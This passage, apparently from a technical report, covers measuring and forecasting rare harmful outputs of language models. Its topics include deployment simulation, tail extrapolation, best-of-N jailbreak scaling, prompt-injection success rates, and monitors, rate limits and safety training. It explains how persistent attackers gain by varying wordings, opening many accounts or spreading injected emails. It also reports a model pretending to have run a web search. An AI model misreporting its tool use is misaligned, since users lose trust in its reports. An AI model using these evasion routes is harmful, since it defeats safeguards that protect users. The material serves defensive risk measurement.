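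The estimated risk for the bad wording is 30/8,000, or about 0.38%, after allowing for harmful answers that the judge missed. For any one clean wording, the upper limit on the risk is 3/8,000, or about 0.038%. If all 25 wordings are equally common, the estimated average risk is 0.015%, but a person who uses the bad wording faces 25 times that risk. The developer should report the bad wording's risk next to the average, and shouldn't describe the other 24 wordings as free of risk.

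## Projecting the rate to a whole deployment

Even a very low harm rate can produce many harmful answers when a system talks to millions of people. If a system gives N answers and its average harm rate per draw is p, the expected number of incidents is

λ = N × p.

At a billion answers a day, a rate of one incident per ten million answers gives about 100 incidents a day, or 36,500 a year. That volume is realistic, since Angell and colleagues put language model use at billions of queries a day.

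The rate has to be an average over the messages people really send. Suppose one message in 1,000 asks about a medicine dose, and one in 10,000 of the answers to those messages is dangerous. The rate over all messages is then one in ten million. A developer who multiplied one in 10,000 by the full billion daily messages would expect 100,000 incidents a day, 1,000 times too many. In the earlier notation, p is the sum of w(c) × Q(c), where w(c) is now request c's share of real traffic.

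### The chance of at least one incident

If incidents are independent, the chance of at least one in N answers is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ 1 − exp(−λ).

The approximation comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. When λ incidents are expected, the chance of exactly k is exp(−λ) × λᵏ / k!. The count has a standard deviation of √λ, so with 100 expected incidents a day, it would fall between about 80 and 120 on 95% of days.

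| Harm rate | Expected incidents a day, at a billion answers | Chance of at least one in a day | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.01 | 1% | 97% |
| 1 in 10 trillion | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 3.6% |

Angell's group approximates the chance of at least one incident as N × p, which is accurate only when N × p is well below 1. In their example of a million queries at a rate of one in a million, this gives 100%, but the true chance is about 63%.

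Draws that fail together, as after a faulty update, leave the expected number unchanged but make the Poisson range far too narrow.

### Weighing incidents by severity

A hundred rude replies in a billion would be an excellent record, since most of the people who received one would be only briefly annoyed. The same rate would be unacceptable if the replies recommended a dangerous dose. At a billion replies a day, a hundred would give that advice. If one reader in 50 followed it and came to serious harm, the chatbot would injure two people a day, or 730 a year.

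A simple count of violations can mislead because it ignores how severe each one is. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking model broke various rules in real ChatGPT conversations in March 2026. They found abusive or threatening content in 63.4 of every 100,000 answers, and unsafe help on self-harm or suicide in 3.7. A total of all violations would mostly consist of the abusive answers, which were about 17 times as common. But if one self-harm failure is more than about 17 times as bad as one abusive answer, self-harm is the bigger problem.

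A developer can also grade severity directly. For its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed its employees' coding sessions with the new model and had an automated monitor score the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 occurred in 0.01% of cases, which would mean about 100 in every million. No case reached level 4, but its true rate could still be above zero.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

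To project a harm rate, a developer needs to know how the new model will behave in ordinary use, before anyone has used it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published in June, describes a method called Deployment Simulation. It has four steps:

1. Sample recent conversations with the current model at random, after removing identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next answer.
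3. Have another model grade the new answers for each kind of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast.
4. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Because the prompts come from real users, the developer doesn't have to guess what people will ask. The prompts also give the new model fewer signs that it is being tested. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, the model labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of the traditional tests.

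The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and lying about tool use. OpenAI registered forecasts for all 20 on March 6, 2026, before it released GPT-5.4. After the release, the researchers improved the simulation, and on April 20 they registered new forecasts, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The published accuracy figures use the April forecasts, which were blind but made after the release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

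### How far off the forecasts were

The median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were far bigger, as these results for GPT-5.4 show:

| Behaviour | Forecast per 100,000 answers | Observed per 100,000 | Error | Observed rate projected to a billion answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent crime | 15.9 | 15.9 | None | 159,000 |
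| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.5 times too high | 37,000 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 times too low | 634,000 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3 times too low | 321,000 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 times too low | 46,000 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 times too low | 352,000 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Misjudging how often this happens is fairly harmless, but an equally large error about medical advice would not be. Across all 20 behaviours, the nine largest errors were all underestimates, which are the dangerous kind.

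The simulation was good at predicting whether a problem would get better or worse. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before. In 13 cases across three releases, the rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of those changes, while the usual test predicted only 7.

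The simulation did less well against the simplest forecast, that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. It was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but no better overall on the registered measure. It beat the forecast for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed substantially. Developers most need to know about these behaviours, but nobody knows before release which ones they will be.

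The researchers traced the errors to two sources, one of which is unrealistic simulation. Replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 should have reproduced its real rates, but for some behaviours the results were far off. Without this problem, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the answers with different software from the live product's, a mismatch they say they have since fixed. Tools are harder to simulate, because web pages and files change between the original conversation and the replay.

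The other source is a change in what people ask. Users may bring new tasks to a new model, and world events or the school year can change the mix of requests. The typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of that. Using only the most recent conversations should help.

OpenAI's later *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) suggests that the simulation has become more realistic. It reports a median error of 1.2 when OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself. But this figure doesn't account for changes in what people ask, so forecasts for a new model could be less accurate.

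### What can pass beneath the detection floor

OpenAI says that its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. This is the method's detection floor. Just below it, a harmful behaviour could cause up to

1,000,000,000 / 200,000 = 5,000

incidents per billion messages. The limit applies to each kind of behaviour separately, so several could go undetected at once. The earlier example of one dangerous answer in ten million is 50 times below the floor.

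A simulation with no failures doesn't guarantee that the rate is below the floor. By the rule of three, 200,000 answers without a failure are compatible with a rate as high as 15 in a million, or 15,000 failures per billion answers. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a one-in-ten-million failure, OpenAI would have to replay about 30 million conversations.

Unknown kinds of misbehaviour have to be more common than known kinds before an audit can detect them, because an auditor usually needs several examples to recognise a pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would notice any new type that appeared at least ten times. With 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, they could rule out new types more common than about 2.9 in 100,000. A new type just below this threshold could cause more than 28,000 incidents per billion answers.

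OpenAI recommends targeted tests and attacks by expert testers for rarer harms. Importance sampling could also lower the minimum rate that testing can detect, but only for harms that someone has thought to look for.

### Forecasting the worst request from a small test

Another approach uses the pattern among the riskiest test requests to predict requests that nobody has tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic researchers, start by measuring the chance p that each test request produces a harmful answer. They convert it to a score,

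ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities. They then assume that among the riskiest requests, the share S(ψ) with a score above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, gives some reason to expect this shape, known as a Gumbel tail. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores. The riskiest of n requests should have a score that a share 1/n of requests exceed, so they set S = 1/n and solve:

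ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a.

Converting the score back gives the forecast probability, exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the tenth-riskiest request (the one-in-100 level) has a harm probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest (the one-in-1,000 level) has 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves from 8 to 4 between these levels. Under the fitted law, it halves again with every further tenfold increase in requests. The riskiest of 10,000 requests should therefore have a harm probability of 10⁻², or 1%, and the riskiest of 100,000 should have 10⁻¹, or 10%, even though no request in the test exceeded 0.01%.

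The forecast is sensitive to small changes in the data. If the one-in-1,000 request had a probability of 10⁻⁵ instead, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 requests would be about 1%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 computer-generated requests for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. With 900 test requests and a deployment of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were that close, and about a third of all forecasts were too low.

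The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that figure and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The absolute errors averaged less than two percentage points because most of the probabilities were very small, but even small probabilities matter when a model gives a billion answers a day.

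A deployment can be dangerous even if no single request is. The researchers therefore also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when each of n requests gets one draw:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

For deployments of up to 500,000 requests, the average error from 1,000 test requests was a factor of about 20.

In most of these experiments, "harmful answer" meant one specific sentence, because a computer can calculate that sentence's probability without generating any answers. A model could give the same instructions in many other words, so the true risk was higher. In a smaller experiment, the researchers generated hundreds of answers per request and checked for a telltale keyword. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5. Angell's group suggests making the same kind of forecast from its own estimates, which cover harmful answers in any wording.

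### Later tests of the method

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real chatbot messages that the dataset's creators had marked as toxic. They measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They forecast the worst case from only 44 messages, far fewer than Jones's group used, and repeated this 200 times for each of 11 models. For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment size. At the worst size for each model, the true probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier to forecast.

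Such failures can happen when a small test misses a whole category of dangerous requests. In another of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the requests. A test of 44 requests has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 requests has a 94% chance of containing at least one. When a test contains none, its ten riskiest requests provide no information about the attacks.

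The tail may also not be straight. The forecast is too low if risk grows faster than the line and too high if risk levels off. A larger test doesn't always give a better forecast. For a similar measure of offensive replies from a small Qwen model, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test messages, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000.

Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two sets of requests can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different worst cases. A type of request that makes up two in every billion messages barely changes the overall mix, but a service that receives a billion messages a day would get about two such requests daily.

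Jones and colleagues argue that going from their experiments to billions of queries takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. That seems too optimistic. When they forecast the worst request, their deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as their tests, whereas going from 1,000 messages to a billion is a millionfold increase. New kinds of request can appear with each tenfold increase. The method can warn that a model is riskier than its test results suggest, but it is less suited to certifying that a model is safe.

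### Checking the forecast after release

Before release, a developer should publish the number of answers it expects to give, the detection floor of its tests and the forecast for each serious harm. Suppose a company expects to give 100 million answers a day and forecasts dangerous medical advice in 2 of every 100,000, or 2,000 incidents a day. If that forecast were 21 times too low, as the one for calculator hacking was, there would be 42,000. If the company has decided to tolerate at most 10,000, it could start with a fifth of its traffic, where the same error would mean 8,400 incidents a day.

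The company could then check the forecast quickly by taking a random sample of one million real answers. The forecast implies about 20 dangerous answers in that sample, while a rate 21 times higher implies about 420. Chance could hardly explain such a difference, so the company would know whether to expand the release or withdraw the model.

The comparison works only if the company measures the same thing both times. In April 2026, OpenAI forecast that 56 in 100,000 GPT-5.5 answers would break its harassment rules. In July, it forecast 8.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI ran both models through the same simulation, it found no significant difference in harassment, so most of the drop probably came from changes in how the company measured it. OpenAI acknowledged that such changes had made it infeasible to check the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly. Keeping a working copy of the old graders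 and software would avoid this problem.

Registering forecasts in advance also helps expose mistakes. Williams and colleagues found that they had registered one of GPT-5.2's rates as 74 in 100,000 when it was 267.7. The error had made their method look better than it was, and they published the results with and without the correction.

Outsiders can run a rougher version of the check with public data. When OpenAI's researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. An auditor could use such estimates to question a company's forecast that seemed several times too low, but not to verify a rate of one in ten million.

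The forecast should also state which users and conversations it covers. OpenAI's study left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and everyone who had opted out of sharing data. It also left out products that other companies build on OpenAI's models, so a company running a medical chatbot on GPT-5.4 would need to make a forecast from its own patients' questions.

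## Testing against users who ask again and again

Most people read the first answer a chatbot gives them, so they face the average risk for their request. A persistent user can ask N times and keep the most harmful answer. If each attempt has an independent chance p of producing a harmful answer, the formula for incidents across a deployment also gives this user's chance of getting at least one:

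1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and 99.996% after 1,000. Halving a small p only doubles the number of attempts a user needs, which hardly matters if a script sends them.

The formula also applies to people who mean no harm and aren't searching for the worst answer. Someone who sends 200 messages during a long crisis, each with a 0.1% chance of a dangerous reply, has an 18% chance of receiving at least one.

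### Why the average rises more slowly

The usual measure of persistence is the attack success rate at N, the share of harmful requests in a test that get at least one harmful answer within N attempts. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2025; first released in December 2024) measured it with an attack that sent each request many times with small random changes. With 10,000 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests for GPT-4o and 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have replaced both, so these figures are mainly of historical interest, but the shape of the curve is still useful. Success kept rising as N grew, but far more slowly than the formula for one request would suggest.

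*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, uses data from that study to explain why. For each of 159 requests, the chance that every attempt would fail shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average over all requests shrank more slowly because some had a very small p.

Suppose a test has 1,000 requests. About 600 give a harmful answer within ten attempts, leaving 400. Another 240 need up to 100 attempts, leaving 160, and another 96 need up to 1,000, leaving 64. If every further tenfold increase in attempts also leaves 40% of the remaining requests, the number left follows a power law, because it shrinks by the same factor each time the number of attempts grows tenfold.

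The mathematics is short. Suppose that for small p, the density of requests with risk p is about C × p^(b−1), where C and b are constants. For small p, (1 − p)ᴺ is close to exp(−Np), so the share of requests that survive N attempts is about

∫ exp(−Np) × C × p^(b−1) dp = C × Γ(b) × N^(−b).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Success rises more slowly when b is smaller, because more of the requests have a risk near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the link holds in both directions, so a power law in the average also requires this pattern among the lowest risks.

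Llama 3 8B was the one exception to this pattern in the data. The attack's success rate against it rose faster than any power law, and the attack eventually succeeded on every request. There was no group of very resistant requests to slow the rise in the average success rate.

### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

Testing every request 1,000 times is expensive. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a cheaper method called SABER. A tester makes about 100 attempts at each request and counts the successes. SABER assumes that p varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. A program finds the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. For large N, the attack success rate is then approximately

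1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α).

Here α plays the part of b in the power law. Take α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that Feng and colleagues chose for a simulation and did not measure on a model. The average success rate for a single attempt is α/(α + β) = 0.4/4.4, or about 9%. The ratio of gamma functions is about 1.69, so the rate at 100 attempts is

1 − 1.69 × 100^(−0.4) ≈ 73%,

and at 1,000 attempts it is about 89%.

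| Attempts per request | If every request had a 9% risk | If risks follow the Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 73% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 89% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 96% |

The approximation is poor for small N, so the 41% comes from the exact version of the formula.

Feng's group tested SABER on 159 harmful requests in 12 combinations of three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges. SABER used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed rate into 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, had an average error of 12.04 points. It predicts that any request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. In the worked example, its forecast for 1,000 attempts would stay near 73% instead of rising to 89%.

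Nine of SABER's 12 forecasts were too low, the worst by six points. These errors are small, but they understate the risk, and the forecasts extrapolated only tenfold beyond the data. The choice of judge could affect the reported success rate more than the extrapolation does. For one attack on Llama-3.1-8B, the measured success rate at 1,000 attempts was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other.

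The Beta distribution also implies that every request will eventually produce a harmful answer. If some requests never can, perhaps because a filter always blocks them, the curve levels off below 100%. Feng's group adds a parameter to the formula for the share of such requests. A tester would struggle to estimate that share, because 100 attempts without a harmful answer are about as likely when p is one in 10,000 as when it is zero.

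The ranking of attacks can also reverse as N grows, so a developer who tries each attack once may misjudge which works better for a persistent attacker. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that used a specially trained model succeeded more often on the first attempt than one that made random changes to the text. By 15 attempts, the random changes had overtaken it, and at 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained model. The trained model probably worked well on some requests and hardly at all on others, while the random changes had a modest chance of working on more of them.

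### What companies report about newer models

The most detailed recent figures concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. They show how the attacker's success rate grows with the number of attempts. We can't use them to estimate how often a persistent user would get dangerous advice, because the attacker is usually not the user and the harm comes from what the agent does rather than what it says.

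According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the success rate would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. A gap like the one at 100 attempts would arise if some targets were much harder than others.

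Attack success also depends on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a coding test, even with 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, the attack success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200.

Newer models do much better on a fixed set of attacks. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. At 15 attempts, the rate was 9.2% for the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. The security firm Gray Swan had collected these attacks in public competitions and kept those that worked on several models.

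An attacker who can practise is far more dangerous. Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models, and gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against Fable 5.1. It succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 (78%). On the coding part of the fixed benchmark, the success rate within 15 attempts was only 0.3%. Anthropic calls the harder test deliberately permissive, because real attackers rarely know the exact scenario in advance or get so many attempts. That is a fair description of most attackers, but a determined one could copy a popular coding agent's setup and practise on it.

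### Repeating a request and varying it

A user who resends the same prompt relies on the randomness in the model's answers, while a user who rewords it also searches for a wording that the model handles badly. The two strategies can give very different results over repeated attempts even when they have the same success rate on the first.

Suppose that 1% of the ways to phrase a request always produce a harmful answer and the rest never do. Someone who picks one wording and repeats it has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, whether they send it once or 1,000 times. Someone who picks a new wording each time has a 63% chance after 100 attempts. If instead every wording carried a 1% risk each time it was sent, both people would have a 63% chance after 100 attempts.

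In general, a user trying to get an unsafe response does at least as well by varying the wording at random as by repeating one randomly chosen wording. Let Q be the chance that one attempt with a given wording succeeds, and q the average of Q over all wordings. With a fresh wording each time, the chance that N attempts all fail is (1 − q)ᴺ. With one repeated wording, it is the average of (1 − Q)ᴺ, which can't be smaller because (1 − Q)ᴺ is a convex function of Q. But a user who has already found a risky wording may do better by repeating it.

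Lowering the temperature can make repeating a request less useful, but a person who varies the wording can still find a version that gets past the model's safeguards every time, much as a spammer rewrites a message until it passes a fixed filter. In a best-of-N attack, each attempt uses a new wording and gets a new random draw, so a developer can't tell from the success rate alone how much each contributed.

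A tester with 100 attempts per request could try ten wordings ten times each. If all the harmful answers come from one wording, the developer has found a specific weakness. If they come from most of the wordings, the model is close to complying with the request in general, and fixing individual phrases won't help much.

### When attempts are not independent

The formula can be badly wrong if one attempt affects the next or if the attempts share a cause. For ten attempts with a 5% chance of success each, the chance of at least one success is 40% if the attempts are independent, 5% if they always succeed or fail together, and 50% if no two can both succeed. The last figure is N × p, the highest the chance can be however the attempts are related.

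Repeated attempts can be closely correlated. If a service fixes the random seed and nothing else changes, every repetition of a request returns the same answer. In a single conversation, the model's earlier replies are also part of its input. A previous refusal might make another more likely, or the user's persistence might make the model more likely to comply, so results from separate conversations don't necessarily apply to one long conversation.

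Attackers can also learn from their failures, which raises p. If p starts at 0.1% and doubles after every ten attempts, the chance of success within 50 attempts is about 27%, compared with about 5% if p stays at 0.1%. A forecast fitted to random variations would miss this improvement.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that adding an adversarial prompt injection can change the growth in success from a slow power law to an exponential. This fits the explanation from Schaeffer's group, because an attack that raised the risk of every request well above zero would remove the resistant requests that keep the average down. SABER's α and β therefore describe one attack on one model with one set of requests, and a tester has to estimate them again when any of these changes.

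For the same reason, many failures by one method provide little evidence about a better one. The software developer Willison (2026) warned that 6,000 failed attempts at prompt injection gave no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. By the rule of three, 6,000 independent failures put the success rate for attempts of that kind below 0.05%, but they set no limit on the success rate of other kinds.

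### Limiting the number of attempts

A limit on attempts works well when p is already small. If a request has a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer, a user with 20 attempts has about a 0.2% chance of getting one. In the Beta example, where the average risk per attempt is 9%, a user limited to ten attempts still gets a harmful answer on 41% of requests, and a user limited to two gets one on 16%.

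The limit also has to apply to the person, but most services can only count accounts. Someone with 500 accounts and 20 attempts on each has 10,000 attempts, which raises the 0.2% chance to 63%. A daily limit has the same weakness, because a patient user can come back for 500 days. Limits don't work for open models, since anyone who downloads the weights can sample from them as many times as they like.

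The effect of a limit also depends on what the service counts. A limit of 20 messages would make a chatbot impractical for ordinary work. A limit on repeating a request the model has just refused would affect far fewer people, although it would sometimes stop a nurse trying to explain why the question was legitimate. The service could offer that nurse a human review instead of another random draw.

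Prompt injection can avoid per-user limits. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to 1,000 inboxes. Each agent sees the email once, so no user exceeds a limit. If each agent had an independent 0.1% chance of obeying it, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. The provider would have to look for similar text across many users' data to notice the attack, which raises privacy questions that a simple counter does not.

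### Detecting a pattern of attempts

A monitor can look at a user's attempts together and block the account if they form a suspicious pattern. Anthropic argues that repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of being detected. How much this helps depends on how often the attacker is detected before succeeding.

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt leads to a block with probability d. The chance that the attacker succeeds before the block is

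p / (p + d − pd).

With p = 0.1% and d = 5%, the attacker's chance of success is about 2%, however many attempts they plan. Without detection, 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of success. But an attacker who can open 50 accounts again has a 63% chance. Detection is therefore much more valuable when new accounts are hard to get, for example because each needs a verified identity or a payment card.

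False alarms limit how strict the monitor can be. If it wrongly blocked one honest user in 10,000 each day, a service with 100 million daily users would block 10,000 people a day. People in crisis might be among the most likely to trigger it, since they often return to the same subject. When they ask about self-harm repeatedly, the service should offer them more help instead of locking their accounts.

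### Adding a second check

A second check can inspect each answer before the user sees it, or each action before an agent carries it out. The filter in the earlier example cut the harm rate from 1% to 0.02%. If its misses are random, the chance of getting at least one harmful output in 1,000 attempts falls from almost 100% to 18%.

Misses are often not random, because a harmful answer that fools the check once may fool it again. Gray Swan's coding test suggests how much this matters. Anthropic ran it with and without probes, which inspect the material an agent reads and flag likely injected instructions. The attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario.

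| Model (with thinking) | Successful attempts, no probes | With probes | Scenarios with a success, no probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

For Fable 5.1, the probes cut successful attempts by 78% but the number of scenarios with at least one success by only 42%. If the remaining successes, 2.05% of attempts, had been spread evenly over the 40 scenarios, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 39 of them. The attacker actually succeeded in 18, so the probes gave good protection in many scenarios and too little in the others.

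Two checks that look at different things may do better. Anthropic's "auto mode" combines the probes with a classifier, a separate program that blocks dangerous actions before the agent takes them. In a test of browser use, attackers had ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that they succeeded at least once in 11 scenarios against Opus 5 with thinking on and no safeguards, and in none with auto mode. That is strong evidence for the combination, although by the rule of three, attacks could still succeed within ten attempts in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios. Anthropic says an attack has to defeat both layers independently, but this doesn't establish that the layers' failures are statistically independent, so a tester should measure the combined miss rate directly instead of multiplying the two separate rates.

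### Reporting the rate and its cost

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts allowed. In a mid-2026 comparison of four companies' safety documents, VentureBeat found that Anthropic showed how success against prompt injection rose with the number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google and Meta reported no such increase.

A fair comparison also requires the same set of attacks. In July 2026, Anthropic reported a 2.0% attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts. In September, the rate for the same model was 4.8% on a larger version of the benchmark with new scenarios and attacks. Someone who compared one model's September score with another's July score could easily rank them wrongly.

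The right N depends on what an attacker can afford, so the report should include the cost of an attempt. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. An attempt with 500 tokens each way would therefore cost

500 × $8/1,000,000 + 500 × $40/1,000,000 = $0.024.

A hundred attempts would cost $2.40 and 1,000 would cost $24. If a model at this price had the risks in the Beta example, someone willing to spend $100 on each request could make about 4,200 attempts at each and would succeed on about 94% of requests. A test that stopped at ten attempts per request, or 24 cents, would have found successes on only 41% of requests. Long reasoning would raise the cost because the model would produce more tokens.

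Besides paying for tokens, an attacker may have to replace blocked accounts and read through the answers to find a useful one. Someone who injects an instruction to transfer money knows it worked when the money arrives. But an untrained person who asks for a long technical answer about a weapon may be unable to tell a correct method from a plausible mistake, so 1,000 answers could be much less useful to them than you would expect from the attack success rate. The developer should estimate the money and effort that repeated attempts would take for the person most likely to make them.

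A useful entry in a safety report might read: "With the output filter on, testers made 100 attempts at each of 200 requests, drawing ten answers to each of ten wordings. They got at least one harmful answer to 12 of the requests, at 2.4 cents per attempt. For eight of those 12, only one wording produced harmful answers." The report should also give the rates at one and ten attempts, and mark any figure for 1,000 attempts as a forecast. The record of attempts could also matter if a court has to decide who is liable for an answer that a user needed hundreds of attempts to get.

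## Cutting the worst outcomes in training and during generation

If tests show too many dangerous answers, a developer can retrain the model, steer it while it generates text, or check its answers before anyone sees them. Researchers have proved mathematical guarantees for several of these methods, ranging from limits on average harm to guarantees that cover every answer. For language models, most of these guarantees depend on a learned cost model, like the one in Safe RLHF, that scores how harmful an answer is. They limit actual harm only as far as those scores are accurate.

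### High confidence in an average

Safe RLHF trains a model until its average cost on sampled prompts is within the limit. The true average may still be too high, because the sample may have been lucky. HC-RLHF, a method from Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, controls this error in two steps. It first trains the model under a deliberately pessimistic constraint,

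average cost + K × standard deviation of the cost ≤ τ,

where τ is the limit and K grows with the confidence the developer wants. It then scores the model's answers to m prompts kept out of training and computes an upper bound on the true average:

U = average cost + t × s/√m.

Here s is the standard deviation of those scores, and t is about 1.28 for 90% confidence with a large sample. If U is within the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model or collect more data.

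The test checks only the average cost, so a model can pass even if it always answers some prompts harmfully. In the earlier example, 99 of 100 prompts get harmless answers at a cost of −1, and one always gets a harmful answer at +50. The average is −0.49 and the limit is zero. If the test uses 100 prompts in exactly these proportions, U is about 0.17 and the model fails. With 4,000 prompts in the same proportions, U is about −0.39 and it passes. The extra data makes it more certain that the average is below the limit, but the same prompt still gets a harmful answer every time.

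Rare, very large costs can also make the test unreliable, because it assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution. If the harmful answer costs +200, the true average is +1.01, above the limit. But 100 randomly chosen prompts have a 37% chance of missing the prompt that produces it. Every score would then be −1 and the model would pass, although the developer asked for an error rate of at most 10%. The paper's alternative, Hoeffding's inequality, needs only a known range for the costs. In this example, no model could pass with fewer than about 46,500 prompts, even if every score were −1.

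In 30 trials with a small Qwen model and a permitted error rate of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model whose average cost was over the limit. If the trials were independent, they put the error rate below about 9.5%, which only just supports the promised 10%. On a Llama model, HC-RLHF met all five limits tested and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, but there was only one run per comparison. The guarantee also assumes that the mix of prompts will stay the same after release.

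### Lowering the whole range of costs

Chittepu and colleagues turned to the tail in March 2026 with a method called RAD, which compares the new model's costs with those of a reference model, here the same model before safety training. The aim is first-order stochastic dominance, which for costs means

Q_new(q) ≤ Q_ref(q) for every q from 0 to 1,

where Q(q) is the cost at quantile q. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 answers from each model and sorts each set from least to most harmful. Under dominance, the new model's answer scores no higher than the reference model's at any position in the line, including the last. The new model is therefore no more likely to exceed any given cost.

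RAD doesn't impose this condition directly. It requires a minimum total improvement:

∫ max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ.

During training, the program samples answers, scores them and estimates the quantiles of the scores. It then uses optimal transport, a way of matching one distribution to another, to work out how a change in the model would affect the total.

This constraint doesn't force an improvement at every quantile, because it leaves out the quantiles where the new model is worse. Suppose every answer from the reference model has a cost of 0, and the new model's answers have a cost of −20 in 99% of cases and +5,000 in the other 1%. The total improvement is 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, well above the κ of 10 that the researchers used. Yet the worst 1% of answers are far worse, and the average cost has risen from 0 to about 30. This model would have failed the limit the researchers set for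 Safe RLHF in their comparison, an average cost of at most −10.

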